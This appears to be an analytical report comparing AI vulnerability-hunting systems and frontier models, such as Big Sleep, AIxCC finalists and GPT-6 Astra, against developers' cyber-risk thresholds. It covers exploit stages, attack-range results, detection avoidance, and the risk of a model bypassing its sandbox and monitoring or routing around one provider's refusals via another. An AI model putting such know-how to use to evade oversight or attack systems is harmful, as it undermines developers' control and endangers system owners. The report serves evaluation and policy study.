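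The 11,353 findings and the 14 CVEs are not directly comparable, because many flaws never get a CVE number, particularly in private code, and maintainers need time to confirm the others. Still, the findings are much weaker evidence than the CVEs, because a finding is only the agent's own judgement until someone confirms it. OpenAI reported that it had cut false positives by more than half during testing, but without the starting rate, this doesn't show how many remained.

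Maintainers have good reason to care about that number. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* acknowledges that maintainers complained to the company of too many poor reports rather than too few reports. Google has a similar concern about AI scanning in its own business. SecurityBrief UK reports Google's estimate that fewer than 7% of findings may be genuine when teams scan code without central coordination. Google was promoting its own coordinated scanner at the time, so the estimate is not neutral, but it helps explain why that scanner runs trial exploits in an isolated sandbox before developers see a report.

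### Anthropic's searches with less scaffolding

A strong model may need less of this machinery. In February 2026, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 search widely used open-source software with standard security tools and minimal instructions. *The Agentic AI Arms Race* (Shea, 2026) reports that the model found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities. This number deserves caution because Shea is relaying Anthropic's own claim and is an executive at a company that sells security products.

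If it is roughly right, the model did with a light scaffold what Big Sleep's developers had considered too open-ended for models in 2024. Much of the work of choosing where to look would have moved from people and surrounding software to the model. Scaffolds may still be useful, though. Google and Mandiant use theirs largely to filter out false alarms, and a count of discoveries doesn't show how many false alarms a search produced.

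In addition to zero-days, Anthropic's researchers have since begun to study flaws that vendors have disclosed but many users have not yet patched. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) consider these disclosed flaws more dangerous in some ways, because the published patch helps an attacker locate the flaw.

### What outsiders can check

The table compares the systems as their developers describe them. It leaves out the Opus 4.6 search because the available account is second-hand.

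| System | Stated isolation | Scaffold | Reported results | Human checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, first SQLite experiment | Sandbox for Python scripts, described for Naptime | Light: four tools and an automatic crash check | One probably exploitable flaw | Staff chose the code changes and assessed and reported the flaw |
| Chrome agent | No general internet access; network allowlist; restricted file access | Heavy: several models, database and critic agent | A 13-year-old sandbox escape; no separate total | Developers review repairs |
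| CodeMender, 2025 | Not described | Heavy: program analysis, tests and reviewing model | 72 fixes in open-source projects | Researchers reviewed every patch |
| Mandiant's AVDH | Not described | Heavy: long chain of specialised agents | 12 CVEs; over 100 critical flaws in private code | Consultants approve the threat description and reproduce every confirmed finding |
| Codex Security | Isolated environments for testing suspected flaws | Moderate: threat description, scan, test and repair | 14 CVEs; 11,353 serious findings | People review proposed repairs |

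Outsiders can check reported flaws in open-source software fairly well, because maintainers decide whether to accept each report and anyone can read the fix. This is how outsiders know that both of the SQLite flaws Big Sleep found were real, even if they doubt Google's account of the attackers.

A published fix, such as one to SQLite, does not show whether the agent that found the flaw was isolated or had unrestricted internet access. Google's description of its Chrome setup and OpenAI's mention of "isolated test environments" are the companies' own claims, published without logs or an independent test. When Google announced the CVE-2025-6965 find, it also cited a white paper on its general approach to limiting "rogue actions" by AI agents, but the announcement does not explain how Google applied that approach to Big Sleep.

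The human checks are a separate protection. A consultant who reproduces an attack can stop a false report from reaching a client, and a developer who reviews a patch can reject a bad one, but neither monitors what the agent does on the network while it searches.

The largest gap in the record is information about failed searches. The DARPA final had a known number of planted flaws, so anyone could judge the finds against that total. A company searching real software has no such total, but it could publish how many projects it searched, how many reports proved false and what each confirmed flaw cost. Mandiant tests every major release of its system on a set of programs with known flaws, but its account gives no scores. Project Zero was unusually open about how its own fuzzing had failed to find the SQLite flaw, but it did not give the same information about Big Sleep's unsuccessful runs.

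## What the developers' cyber thresholds require

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic supplied most of the models that the AIxCC finalists used, and each company has published a framework for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework has two cyber thresholds, which describe attacks that a model could carry out. Google DeepMind's has one, which depends on how much harm the model would add. Anthropic's main safety policy has no cyber threshold.

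### The wording of the thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could lead to severe harm, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the lower cyber threshold, High, if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating entire operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating both the discovery and the exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

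A model can also reach the higher threshold, Critical, in two ways. It could use tools to find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems and write working exploits for them without human intervention. Or it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

For the photo site described earlier, noticing the missing length check would be discovery, and a script that collects passwords from the returned captions would be exploitation. An end-to-end operation would start from an instruction such as "get this company's customer records". The model would have to choose the photo site as a way in, get past the company's other defences and copy out the records.

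A system that only finds flaws therefore does not match any of OpenAI's descriptions. Repairs, which AIxCC rewarded most, don't count towards either threshold.

An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the High threshold vague and the Critical threshold extremely high. It also warns that AI could make human hackers far more effective before it automates their work, and that the High threshold might not cover this. The threshold could still apply, because OpenAI introduces its two kinds of automation with "including by", which makes them examples rather than conditions. But OpenAI gives no example of a model that removes a bottleneck by assisting people, so it's unclear whether such a model would count.

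Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, clearly covers assistance. A model reaches "Cyber uplift level 1" if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. This threshold is broader than OpenAI's but harder to test. An evaluator can run an exploit to see whether it works, but expected harm also depends on how many attackers would use the model, whom they would attack and how well defenders would respond.

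The table breaks the thresholds into clauses.

| Clause | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Google DeepMind: Cyber uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Zero-days "of all severity levels" | Not specified |
| Developing exploits | Automated "discovery and exploitation" | "functional zero-day exploits" | Not specified |
| Hardened targets | "reasonably hardened targets", for end-to-end operations only | "many hardened real-world critical systems" for exploits; "hardened targets" for attacks | Not specified |
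| End-to-end operations | Alternative to discovery and exploitation | Alternative to zero-day exploits; the strategies must be novel | Not specified |
| Absence of human help | "automating" | "without human intervention" for exploits; "only a high level desired goal" for attacks | Not required |
| Scale of harm | Removes bottlenecks to scaling operations | No figure in the threshold | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |

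Some of these clauses are much easier to test than others. Testers can clearly establish whether an exploit works, but OpenAI's threshold doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or what defences make a target "hardened". *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that setting and evaluating cyber thresholds can be difficult.

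METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sets a numerical threshold, which a model reaches when it solves half of the offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR does not present the template as its recommendation. Two evaluators could agree on whether a model had reached this threshold, but performance on set challenges may be a poor predictor of the model's ability to attack a defended company.

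### Anthropic and Meta

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research in key fields. A model that was extremely good at hacking would not cross any of them for that reason alone. Anthropic could still discuss cyber risks in the reports it publishes under the policy every three to six months, because the four thresholds are only the minimum these reports must cover.

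Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with a California law and which sorts model capabilities into tiers. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company also divides cyber requests to its Fable 5 model into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign, and uses these categories to decide whether the model should allow, monitor or block them. The categories apply to what a user asks for, whatever level of capability the model has reached. Anthropic's regulatory proposals, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, name cyber risk as one of four catastrophic risks that the law should address.

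METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes Meta's Frontier AI Framework among twelve published policies. OpenAI says Meta's framework helped shape its five criteria for choosing which capabilities to track. The table omits Meta; only one AIxCC finalist used a model based on Meta's Llama.

### OpenAI's unfinished revision

OpenAI last updated its framework on 15 April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting it, but OpenAI does not appear to have published the revision by December. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from 18 November, describes new procedures, including safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and a safety review before a model moves to its next stage of development or release.

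In the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. On 1 September 2026, it announced that a model called Astra had reached that level. The public rules for Astra therefore still seem to be the ones OpenAI had planned to replace by then. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for Californian and European law, overlaps with the older framework but is not the planned update.

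### What crossing a threshold triggers

For a model at the High threshold, OpenAI requires security controls during development and protection against misuse before external release. Before large-scale internal use, it also requires safeguards against a misaligned model, one that might cause harm on its own initiative. A vulnerability agent used only in-house could therefore still be subject to requirements.

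At the Critical threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. It must halt further development until it has specified what would meet a Critical standard, which the 2025 framework does not contain. OpenAI discusses safeguards for critical capabilities in its Astra announcement, but outsiders have no published version of the framework to compare them with.

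Google's requirements are lighter in two respects. Google DeepMind requires protection against misuse only for external deployment, so a model that reached its cyber threshold could continue to power an internal agent such as Big Sleep without that protection. (Google has separate misalignment rules that can apply to high-risk internal use.) It also recommends only moderately strict security for the model's weights, because it expects automated cyber defence and adaptation by society to limit the damage from a theft. Before a broad external release, Google has to prepare a safety case and judge the remaining risk acceptable.

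Both companies can take competitors' releases into account, so the same capability could lead to different safeguards. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, but it must announce the change publicly and remain more protective than that developer. Google may consider whether similarly capable models are already available with weaker protection.

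Google and OpenAI include isolation in their rules for different reasons. Google lists processing untrusted input in a sandbox as one possible way to protect model weights from outsiders. OpenAI is also concerned with containing the model itself. It warns that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might bypass the sandboxes and monitoring that constrain it, which could undermine OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. OpenAI accepts restricted permissions and a lack of output channels as possible safeguards against a misaligned model, but these only work if the model can't bypass them.

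### Who decides

At OpenAI, evaluators send their results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group can conclude that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for more research. It then recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

In its November post, OpenAI is less definite about the group's role, saying only that decisions about whether the protections at each stage are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the group. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, whose staff do the underlying work. OpenAI disputes the report.

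Google DeepMind assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming the people or committee. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the new version as an improvement overall but criticises its thin section on governance and its reliance on internal judgement.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's policy, make the final decision on the risks the policy covers. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors already create, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Anthropic must sometimes get a public review by outside experts, but the reviewers cannot block a release. OpenAI's and Google's frameworks do not give outside evaluators a veto either.

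### When a developer "cannot rule out" a capability

Developers sometimes apply a threshold's safeguards because they can't show that a model falls below it. This precautionary designation doesn't mean they have found that the model has the capability, although the safeguards may be the same in either case.

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was planning and evaluating as though every new model could reach the High threshold. Scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI was preparing for that trend to continue, which did not require it to decide whether any particular model had reached High.

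OpenAI moved from precaution to a finding on Astra in less than a month. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that recent internal evaluations and expert assessments meant the company could not rule out Critical capabilities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. By 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI believed that Astra did meet it, according to *Path to Astra*.

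Even this finding involved judgement, because the scores OpenAI sets in advance under the framework only indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. The final determination also depends on other evidence and on how reliable the tests were. The September announcement also paraphrases the threshold in weaker terms, describing a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The framework's wording is "without human intervention", and it requires exploits of all severity levels in critical systems. A system that needs occasional help from a person would therefore meet the paraphrase but not the framework's wording, though the difference may only reflect writing for a wider audience.

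Precaution is a sensible basis for safeguards, since wrongly clearing a model could do much more harm than delaying it. But a precautionary designation is weak evidence of capability. If a model solves every puzzle in a set of hacking exercises, the developer can no longer use those exercises to show that the model is safe, but it still doesn't know whether the model could break into a hardened network. A developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" a capability may therefore reflect the limits of its tests as much as the model's abilities.

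The same problem has arisen with other thresholds. Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its former thresholds for AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk. As a precaution, Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn it that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google DeepMind (2025) also says it applies some mitigations before a model reaches that level.

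A negative result is also provisional. OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone may later build a better scaffold for the model.

### The model or the whole system

That caveat is especially important for a CRS because one team builds the scaffold and several other companies supply the models, an arrangement that no framework plainly covers.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind consider more than the bare model. OpenAI's framework covers its own agentic systems, including important internal ones, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. Its evaluators are supposed to use the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Google DeepMind applies its critical levels to "models or systems" and tries to test the kinds of systems that people are likely to build with a model. But each company uses its framework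 to decide what to do with its own technology, and neither has committed to assessing another team's finished product.

Atlantis could call on models from three developers. If each model fell short of a cyber threshold in its developer's tests but a system combining them crossed it, the developers might not find out, because each would see only the requests sent to its own model. If one provider blocked a request, the system could try another.

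Anthropic's proposed regulation would leave a similar gap. It would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. It would not cover a small team that built a powerful scaffold around existing models.

Developers have good practical reasons to assess the model alone. They can train it to refuse requests, monitor its use or withhold it, but they cannot control scaffolds built by others. Scaffolds are also too numerous and change too quickly for developers to test every combination, and a standard setup makes models easier to compare. If Anthropic's claims about Claude Opus 4.6's lightly scaffolded search are right, elaborate scaffolds may also matter less as models improve.

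One argument for assessing the whole system is that results depend on the setup. In the Naptime experiments, GPT-4 Turbo's score depended heavily on its tools and the number of attempts it was allowed. Google accepts a version of this argument for another risk, as it expects faster AI research to come more from "systems of models integrated with workflows" than from a model alone. The system also determines which machines a model can reach, what credentials it holds and who can stop it, and a test of the model alone doesn't cover any of these.

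Testing a model in the strongest available scaffold is a reasonable compromise for deciding whether to release it, provided that developers use the strongest one. A developer could run its model inside a published system such as Atlantis, but the difficulties Chin and colleagues reported would make this laborious. The test would also miss any advantage from combining the model with competitors' models. An evaluator with access to several companies' models could test for that, but current frameworks do not require it.

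## How close the systems come to the thresholds

OpenAI's cyber thresholds cover finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits for them and carrying out whole attacks. The finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) and Google's Big Sleep have found vulnerabilities, but no published test covers whether they can write exploits or carry out whole attacks. General-purpose models went much further in 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed a simulated attack on a company network. Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview had found and exploited zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote working exploits for zero-days in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

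In the table, "shown" means that someone has published a result. "Not tested" means only that nobody has, and the system might still succeed.

| Clause | AIxCC finalists, 2025 | Big Sleep, 2024–2025 | Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Shown, including 25 zero-days | Shown, including zero-days in SQLite | Shown in exercises; Anthropic also reported zero-days | Shown, including zero-days in several kinds of product |
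| Developing exploits | Not tested | None published | Shown in exercises; Anthropic also reported exploits for zero-days | Shown, including for zero-days |
| Hardened targets | Not tested | Flaws found in heavily tested software, but no attack on it | Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview exploited major operating systems and browsers | Shown for one browser and one operating system; an outside tester saw no success on fully hardened targets |
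| End-to-end operations | Not tested | Not tested | Shown on small, undefended networks, starting from inside | Shown in long exercises; no result against a staffed defence |
| Absence of human help | Shown for finding and patching | Partial: staff chose the code to examine | Shown in exercises, once people had set the goal | Shown for exploits, with experts supervising |
| Scale of harm | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | OpenAI's judgement |

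The AIxCC systems showed strong autonomy, running for almost six days while their builders had no access to them. But they found and repaired flaws, whereas OpenAI's clauses about autonomy concern exploits and attacks.

The last row matters most for Google DeepMind's threshold, which depends on how much a model adds to expected harm. The finalists' code is public, so attackers could try to use it. They have probably gained little from it so far, because the systems are hard to run outside the teams that built them. Zhang and colleagues still list adapting these designs to generate exploits automatically among the possible harms of publishing their study.

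### From a competition crash to a useful exploit

DARPA accepted a proof of vulnerability (PoV) once it reliably crashed the program in its harness. To turn that into something useful in an attack, a person or an AI system would usually have to:

1. Reach the flaw in the finished product. The real photo site might resize or reject a doctored image before it gets to the caption reader.
2. Control the failure. A crash shows that the program touched the wrong memory, but an attacker needs to choose what it reads or overwrites.
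3. Get past the defences in the released version. Modern systems load programs at unpredictable addresses, for example, so the attacker may have to discover an address first.
4. Gain something, often by making the machine run the attacker's commands. If the program runs in a restricted process, as Chrome's renderer does, this may take another flaw.
5. Make the exploit dependable, because one that works on a test machine may fail on other versions or settings.
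6. Use it in an operation, which means delivering it, moving on to other machines and reaching the data or equipment before defenders react.

The final tested none of these stages. The work they involve depends on the flaw. The caption reader leaks memory to anyone who uploads the right image, so its exploit could be a short script. A PoV for a command injection in Java may also be close to an exploit, because it already makes the program run a command the attacker supplied. Most of the C flaws and many of the Java ones were further from an exploit, and some could probably never do more than take a service offline.

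ExploitBench, a public benchmark, gives a rough scale for the middle stages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it uses 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and divides 16 checkable achievements into five tiers. From lowest to highest, the tiers are reaching the faulty code, causing a crash or similar misbehaviour, gaining limited control over the engine's memory, reading and writing memory freely, and running code of the model's choice. An AIxCC-style PoV would earn credit only in the lowest two.

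By this measure, the systems in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge went further than their successors, because proofs of vulnerability that took control of the processor belong in the top tier. But those systems attacked custom programs on DECREE, an operating system made for such contests, rather than hardened software in real use.

Big Sleep also got only as far as causing a crash. Google judged the first SQLite flaw the agent found probably exploitable but published no exploit. If Google's account is right, CVE-2025-6965 is better evidence that Big Sleep can help find flaws that matter to attackers, but other people were planning the attack. The agent also did not meet OpenAI's definition of working without human help, since staff chose where it looked.

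On the published evidence, neither the AIxCC systems nor Big Sleep reached OpenAI's High threshold. The threshold's general wording about bottlenecks might cover a system that only finds flaws. If attackers were held back mainly by a shortage of flaws, making flaws easy to find would remove a bottleneck even if people still wrote every exploit. This is a reasonable worry about much stronger systems, but a stretch for the 2025 ones, which depended on ready-made harnesses and often found flaws of little use to an attacker. Attackers can also choose from many known flaws that users have not patched.

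### GPT-6 Astra and exploits

OpenAI tested Astra on several of the stages that AIxCC left out. One benchmark, ExploitGym, starts almost exactly where a competition system stopped. Each of its 869 challenges supplies the source code, a known flaw and an input that triggers it. The model must use these to write an exploit that runs code on a restricted remote machine and retrieves a secret string. Partial progress earns no credit. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used fewer tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

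Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which gives full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts ends with the model running its own code. A model that succeeded on one attempt in five for every flaw would also score 100%, so the score doesn't show that Astra succeeds on every attempt.

Astra may also have memorized some of the answers. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different V8 flaw from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI says it used 20 flaws, all of high severity. Astra again ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during this test.

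The most direct evidence on the Critical threshold comes from two longer experiments. OpenAI gave Astra the source code and working copies of a browser and an operating-system kernel (the core of the system), along with common research tools and web access. Astra could run up to 64 subagents in Codex, OpenAI's standard coding scaffold. Security experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

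After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran code on the machine. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. According to OpenAI, opening an HTML file in the browser was enough to trigger the attack.

Astra needed less than 12 hours to write a kernel exploit that raised an ordinary user's privileges to those of an administrator. OpenAI's two accounts of the exploit differ. On 1 September, the company wrote that Astra had combined several flaws, but two days later it wrote that the final exploit used one of the several flaws Astra had found. The difference affects how hard the task was, but not whether the exploit worked.

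These results clearly match one of OpenAI's examples for High, which is automating both the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. They match Critical less closely. Astra worked with very little human input, although people chose the targets and noticed that the first browser was the wrong version. But the threshold requires exploits of every severity level in "many" hardened, critical systems, and OpenAI names only one browser-type target and one kernel.

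Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, runs the FrontierCyber tests on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases that used previously unknown flaws (zero-days). One of these flaws let someone without an account read and change any data in a widely used database system.

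Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group. These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's own experiments. Irregular may have used a stricter definition of hardening or given the model less time, but we can't tell from the published summary. OpenAI based its conclusion that Astra is Critical on a few impressive results. That conclusion is defensible, but the public evidence does not show that Astra meets every part of the threshold.

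### Attacks on simulated networks

An exploit gives an attacker control of one program or machine. The best public evidence about complete attacks comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to take it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

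AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts in April 2026. It completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported six successes in ten attempts for a newer version of Mythos Preview and three in ten for GPT-5.5.

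With only ten attempts, a difference between three successes and six could easily be chance (a two-sided test gives p = 0.37). AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence that the newer version had improved. It simulates an attack on an industrial control system. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of that network and never finished. The newer version completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

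These ranges lack several things that a well-run company would have:

- people watching the network and responding to an attack
- defensive software that detects or blocks intruders
- any penalty for actions that would set off an alarm

Experts also built each range with a route to the goal. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks once someone gives it access. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives the same warning about GPT-5.5.

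The results therefore don't meet OpenAI's example of whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". They are even weaker evidence that models meet the Critical clause on attacks, which requires new strategies, because a model can finish a range by combining familiar techniques. But many real networks are small and poorly defended. A model that could attack thousands of them cheaply might remove a bottleneck to scaling up attacks without defeating a hardened target, and the general wording of the High threshold could cover that.

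Irregular's tests of Astra hint at what results on a defended range might look like. In the short exercises, Astra succeeded every time in simulated network attacks but only 52% of the time at avoiding detection. It solved nine of ten longer attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59% across all ten. These results suggest that avoiding detection is still a weak point, though a model that can try again may not need to be reliable.

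AISI has also used models in a defended setting. Over two weeks, its staff had several frontier models search a test copy of AISI's own research platform for configuration mistakes. AISI reports several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users of its cloud environment. This is good evidence that models can find weaknesses in a system whose owners take security seriously. But the defenders ran the search, and AISI does not present it as a test of whether a model could break in unaided.

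In April and May, AISI announced plans for tougher ranges with active defences. It had listed no results from them on its blog by 26 October 2026.

### How fast the models are improving

AISI also tracks a cyber time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a chosen probability, in AISI's case 80%. Task length is the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an estimated horizon of 16 minutes. The tasks are separate exercises, such as analysing a program without its source code or breaking into a web application, and don't include the ranges.

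In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised this to every 4.7 months since late 2024. The difference adds up quickly:

```
growth over t months = 2^(t / doubling time in months)

doubling time 8 months:    2^(12 / 8)   = 2.8 times in a year
doubling time 4.7 months:  2^(12 / 4.7) = 5.9 times in a year
```

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a steeper trend.

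The systems are hard to measure partly because the test has become too easy for them. Its longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks are estimated to take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. Taken at face value, these results would put both models past the example threshold in METR's template, which requires success on half of the offensive challenges that take an expert eight hours. But six tasks are a small sample, and AISI has few human timings for them.

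AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. This limit understates what the newest models can do. Without it, they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. On the ranges, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. A developer that tests a model on a small budget could therefore conclude that it falls below a threshold, even though an attacker who can pay for more tokens could get it to cross that threshold.

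The trend is better supported than any single value. When AISI left out one model at a time, its February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's tests on software tasks. However, no formula relates a time horizon to the clauses in OpenAI's or Google's thresholds, and AISI states that it can't predict from its evidence when AI will reach a particular capability threshold.

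### Official designations

OpenAI is the only one of the three main developers known to have placed models at named cyber levels.

| Date | Model | OpenAI's position | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High | Precaution |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra, before release | Critical could not be ruled out | Precaution |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Finding |

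The first and last rows are less than seven months apart. OpenAI's September announcement describes the February model only as the first it had treated as High. The company's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex described that designation as precautionary, so the two dates do not show how long it took to get from a proven High capability to a proven Critical one. OpenAI made the August statement the day after reaching its conclusion and based it on evaluations from the preceding few days.

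Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's framework, so OpenAI can't give a more capable successor a higher rating. OpenAI has also retired the two tests it used for the High level, a set of hacking exercises and CVE-Bench, because models now do too well on them.

A designation describes what a model can do with the right tools and access, which may be far more than an ordinary customer can get from it. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration exploit. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access for approved defensive work, Astra completed 92%.

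Google DeepMind does not appear to have announced that any of its models has reached Cyber uplift level 1. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview could not have crossed one under it, whatever its results on AISI's ranges. The lack of a designation from these companies is therefore not evidence that their models are weaker than Astra or GPT-5.3-Codex. No new model appears to have received a public cyber designation in or after October 2026.

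Designations also don't cover developers without such a framework, some of which publish their models' weights. In July 2026, AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, open-weight models would match the first version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. A joint assessment by AISI and its US counterpart, which AISI also listed in July, found that another recent model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading closed American models.

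### An old scaffold with a new model

One of the 2025 competition systems might cross a threshold if it used Astra. This is an inference from how well those systems did with 2025 models. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the AIxCC challenges in which a complete finalist system used 2026 models.

The most relevant evidence is about patching. Zhang and colleagues used a model from February 2025 for their own laboratory tests, but they also cite Team Atlanta's 2026 evaluation of coding agents that repair vulnerabilities. They call recent results in finding and repairing bugs striking. Better repairs would help defenders but would not bring a system closer to OpenAI's thresholds.

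Changing the model should be fairly easy now, because the platform that Chin and colleagues built for the old systems sends every model request through a shared proxy, which chooses the model and enforces the spending limit. Changing what the system does with the model's answers would be harder. An AIxCC scaffold directs its models to produce a crash and then a patch. With a stronger model, it would probably produce more proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) and better patches, but it still wouldn't direct the model to write an exploit.

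To get exploits, someone would have to give the system a different goal, replace the harness with a realistic target and check for something more than a crash, such as the secret string ExploitGym uses. These changes look modest for a skilled team. But if the modified system then crossed a threshold, the model would be the main reason, because Astra already wrote its browser and kernel exploits in a standard coding scaffold. An old design might even limit the model. Buttercup, for example, gives models small, well-defined tasks, which would leave Astra little room to try different approaches for 29 hours.

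Scaffolding may matter more for models that fall just short of a threshold. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) points to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that did just as well with more scaffolding. That result concerns finding flaws, and it is unclear whether it also holds for exploits. If it does, a developer that tests its model in a simple scaffold could miss a capability that an outside team would find with more scaffolding.

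Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to allow simpler systems. They also think it will remain useful to combine models with fuzzers and other conventional tools, as in AIxCC, because models working alone still invent facts and give different answers from one run to the next. Their view supports the idea that a good scaffold helps a 2026 model, but nobody has measured how much.

A high score on a rerun would be hard to interpret unless the researchers planted new flaws. The challenges have become public since the final, so a 2026 model's training data might include the flaws and their repairs, as Astra's apparently included some of ExploitBench.

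### Objections to the evidence

OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, ran most of the tests and decided that Astra had met it. It had an incentive to rate Astra low, to avoid delays and restrictions, and an incentive to rate it high, to advertise a powerful model. Irregular's results support OpenAI's by showing a similarly large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, but the public has seen them only in OpenAI's summary. The zero-days should eventually provide a better check. OpenAI has reported them to the software's maintainers and is withholding the products' names while users may still be unprotected. Once the maintainers publish fixes, outsiders could confirm that the flaws existed if OpenAI identifies which ones Astra found.

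Another limitation is that Astra had the source code, as the AIxCC systems did. This matters less for open-source software, since attackers can read the same code. For closed-source software, OpenAI used SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can understand compiled programs without their source. Astra solved 99.2% of the 262 challenges in at least one of four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The programs came from private projects, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised them. Understanding a program is only a step towards exploiting it, so the benchmark does not show that Astra could have written its browser exploit without the source.

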